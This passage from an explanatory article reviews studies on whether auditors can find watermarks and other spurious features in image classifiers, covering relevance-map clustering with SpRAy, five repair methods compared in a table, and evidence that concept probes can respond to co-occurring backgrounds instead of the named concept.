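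On one of the two datasets, the classifier was 98% to 100% accurate with relevance maps of unmarked images from unrelated classes. According to Cardozo and colleagues, a person would see nothing suspicious in those maps. On the other dataset, it was 59% to 69% accurate with such maps. The maps can therefore contain evidence of a mark even if the inspector never sees a marked image.

An auditor would struggle to use this evidence, because Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each mark and so had to know the mark and plant it in many networks first. The classifier also doesn't show what the mark looks like. The method would help with unknown marks only if a classifier trained on some marks could recognise others, and they didn't test this.

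### Watermarks of varying opacity on faces

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests whether researchers can find and repair such problems when data is scarce. For one dataset, Delzer and Bender added a watermark to the bottom-right corner of every picture in a set of celebrity faces. The network had to decide whether the person was smiling. The watermark's opacity varied continuously, and they counted it as bold above 50%.

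In one version, the watermark was bold in 98% of the smiling faces and faint in 98% of the others. The 1,000 training and validation pictures therefore included only 10 smiling faces with a faint watermark and 10 unsmiling faces with a bold one. A ResNet-18 reached 94% accuracy on the validation pictures, which had the same bias, but only 51.3% on a balanced test set. The watermark stood out clearly in the relevance maps that Delzer and Bender present.

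SpRAy, which clusters relevance maps, was used to sort the faces by watermark. Of the 500 unsmiling faces, 30 were assigned to the bold group. Only 6 of these had a bold watermark, so precision was 20%, and 4 of the 10 unsmiling faces with a bold watermark were missed. Of the smiling faces, 12 were assigned to the faint group, 7 of them correctly.

In a second version, half of the unsmiling faces had a bold watermark, while the smiling faces almost always had a faint one. Delzer and Bender could not obtain usable groups from this version. Watermarks had been one of SpRAy's original successes, and the poor results surprised them. They suggest that the watermarks' continuous opacity and the very small groups may have made the task harder.

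Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups on any of the researchers' datasets. They had to try many settings, plot the results and draw the boundaries by hand, and they already knew which mark they wanted to find. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups.

### Which repairs worked and what they needed

Delzer and Bender then compared five ways to repair the network. DFR retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. P-ClArC removes the mark's direction from the internal features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction.

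The fifth method, CFKD, alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer. In one example, the altered face had the same mouth but a bolder watermark, and the network now classified it as smiling. A teacher who judges only the smile would say the answer should not have changed. CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label, which trains the network to ignore the watermark.

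The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of smile and watermark. "First version" means the faces with mostly bold watermarks on smiles.

| Method | Images that need watermark labels | First version, true labels | First version, SpRAy labels | Second version, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | None | 51.3% | 51.3% | 59.4% |
| DFR | Some | 57.5% | 54.0% | 58.2% |
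| Group DRO | All | 56.3% | 59.6% | 64.0% |
| P-ClArC | Some | 65.9% | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| RR-ClArC | Some | 68.7% | 57.0% | 80.5% |
| CFKD | None | 79.6% | 79.6% | 86.6% |

With true labels, RR-ClArC came second on both versions, but it lost most of its advantage with SpRAy's labels. The validation set contained only two pictures from each rare group, so a few wrong labels could lead the researchers to select a poor network.

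CFKD, which Bender helped develop, had the highest accuracy in six of the study's nine dataset versions, although it brought no improvement in one set of tissue images. It comes closest to what an auditor needs, because the teacher doesn't have to know about the watermark in advance. But the teacher in these experiments was another network that the researchers had trained on a balanced version of the data, which an auditor doesn't have. A human teacher would have to judge four altered copies of each of the 1,000 pictures, and the method takes more work with more than two classes.

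### What a node labelled "watermark" may respond to

A concept graph can mislead an auditor even if it contains a node with the right name. Several of the graph methods recognise concepts with a linear classifier, or probe, and researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on new images. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that a probe can be accurate while responding largely to something that merely appears alongside the concept.

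Their experiment used 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For horses, it worked as follows:

1. Train a probe to separate 50 pictures with horses from 50 without.
2. Collect 50 other pictures without horses that the probe wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
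4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, half of which contain horses.

The second probe never saw a horse during training. Across all 148 concepts, probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. By comparison, the cosine between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, was only 0.44. Part of the similarity between the two probes comes from the design, because the second probe learns from pictures the first one selected. But visualisations also suggested that the ordinary probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation. Many probes for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

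The probes were partly right. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shifted the features along the direction for "dog", the scores for dog breeds rose in about 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes.

Suppose an auditor trains a "watermark" probe on product photos. If 80% of the watermarked photos have a plain white background and only 30% of the others do, a probe that detects only the background is 75% accurate on a balanced test. Its node would be active for unmarked cartons on a white background and might miss a watermark on a street scene. The node's edge to "carton" would describe how the background affects the classifier. The probe is called "watermark" because of the pictures the auditor chose to train it on, and the name doesn't guarantee that it responds to the lettering.

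Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that people readily assume a probe has learned the concept they gave it. Researchers tend to examine directions from unsupervised methods more closely, because those have no name until someone looks at the images. An auditor can reduce the problem by training the probe on pairs of pictures that differ only in the watermark, or by outlining the lettering and training the probe to locate it. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on outlines responded more to the object and less to its surroundings. Both methods require the auditor to have found the watermark already.

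### How clusters help an inspector

Supporters of inspection can reply that these experiments made marks harder to find than they are for someone who holds the dataset. Adebayo and colleagues' measure for unknown marks assumes that the inspector sees only unmarked images, but a dataset auditor also has the marked ones. If the mark is as common as the source tag on the horses, even a small random sample will probably include it.

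If only 1% of a class carries the mark, the auditor would need to look at about 300 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing it. Ranked clusters and automatic scores address this problem. If a method puts most of the marked pictures in one cluster, the auditor can see the mark by looking at a few pictures from each cluster. Adebayo and colleagues did not test relevance-map clustering, so their negative results don't apply to it directly.

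Delzer and Bender's failures also give some support to this reply. They hoped SpRAy would separate their tissue images by the two hospitals' colours, but it grouped images with a black bar across part of the picture, which appeared only in the healthy class. In another dataset, it grouped faces by background colour when they wanted to separate men from women. Nobody had planted either feature or told the researchers to look for it. They did not test whether the networks relied on these features, but an auditor could, for example by adding the black bar to other images.

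### When the right cluster looks ordinary

The black bar was easy to recognise once it appeared in a cluster, but a slight blur, a faint wave pattern or a small distortion of the whole image may not be. An auditor could look at a cluster containing only marked horses and not notice the mark. The relevance maps offer little help with such marks, since even the known blur hardly showed up in them. An auditor might also mistake a harmless feature that the pictures share by chance, such as a brown coat, for the mark.

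Averaging the pictures in a cluster can reveal some faint marks. Suppose a fixed pattern changes a pixel's brightness by 4 levels out of 255, while ordinary pictures vary at that pixel with a standard deviation of 60. In the average of 400 marked pictures, the ordinary variation shrinks to 3 levels but the pattern stays at 4. A pattern that covers the whole image might then become visible. Averaging doesn't reveal a trigger that differs from image to image, because its changes to the pixels cancel out, or a blurred background, because an average of many photographs is blurred anyway.
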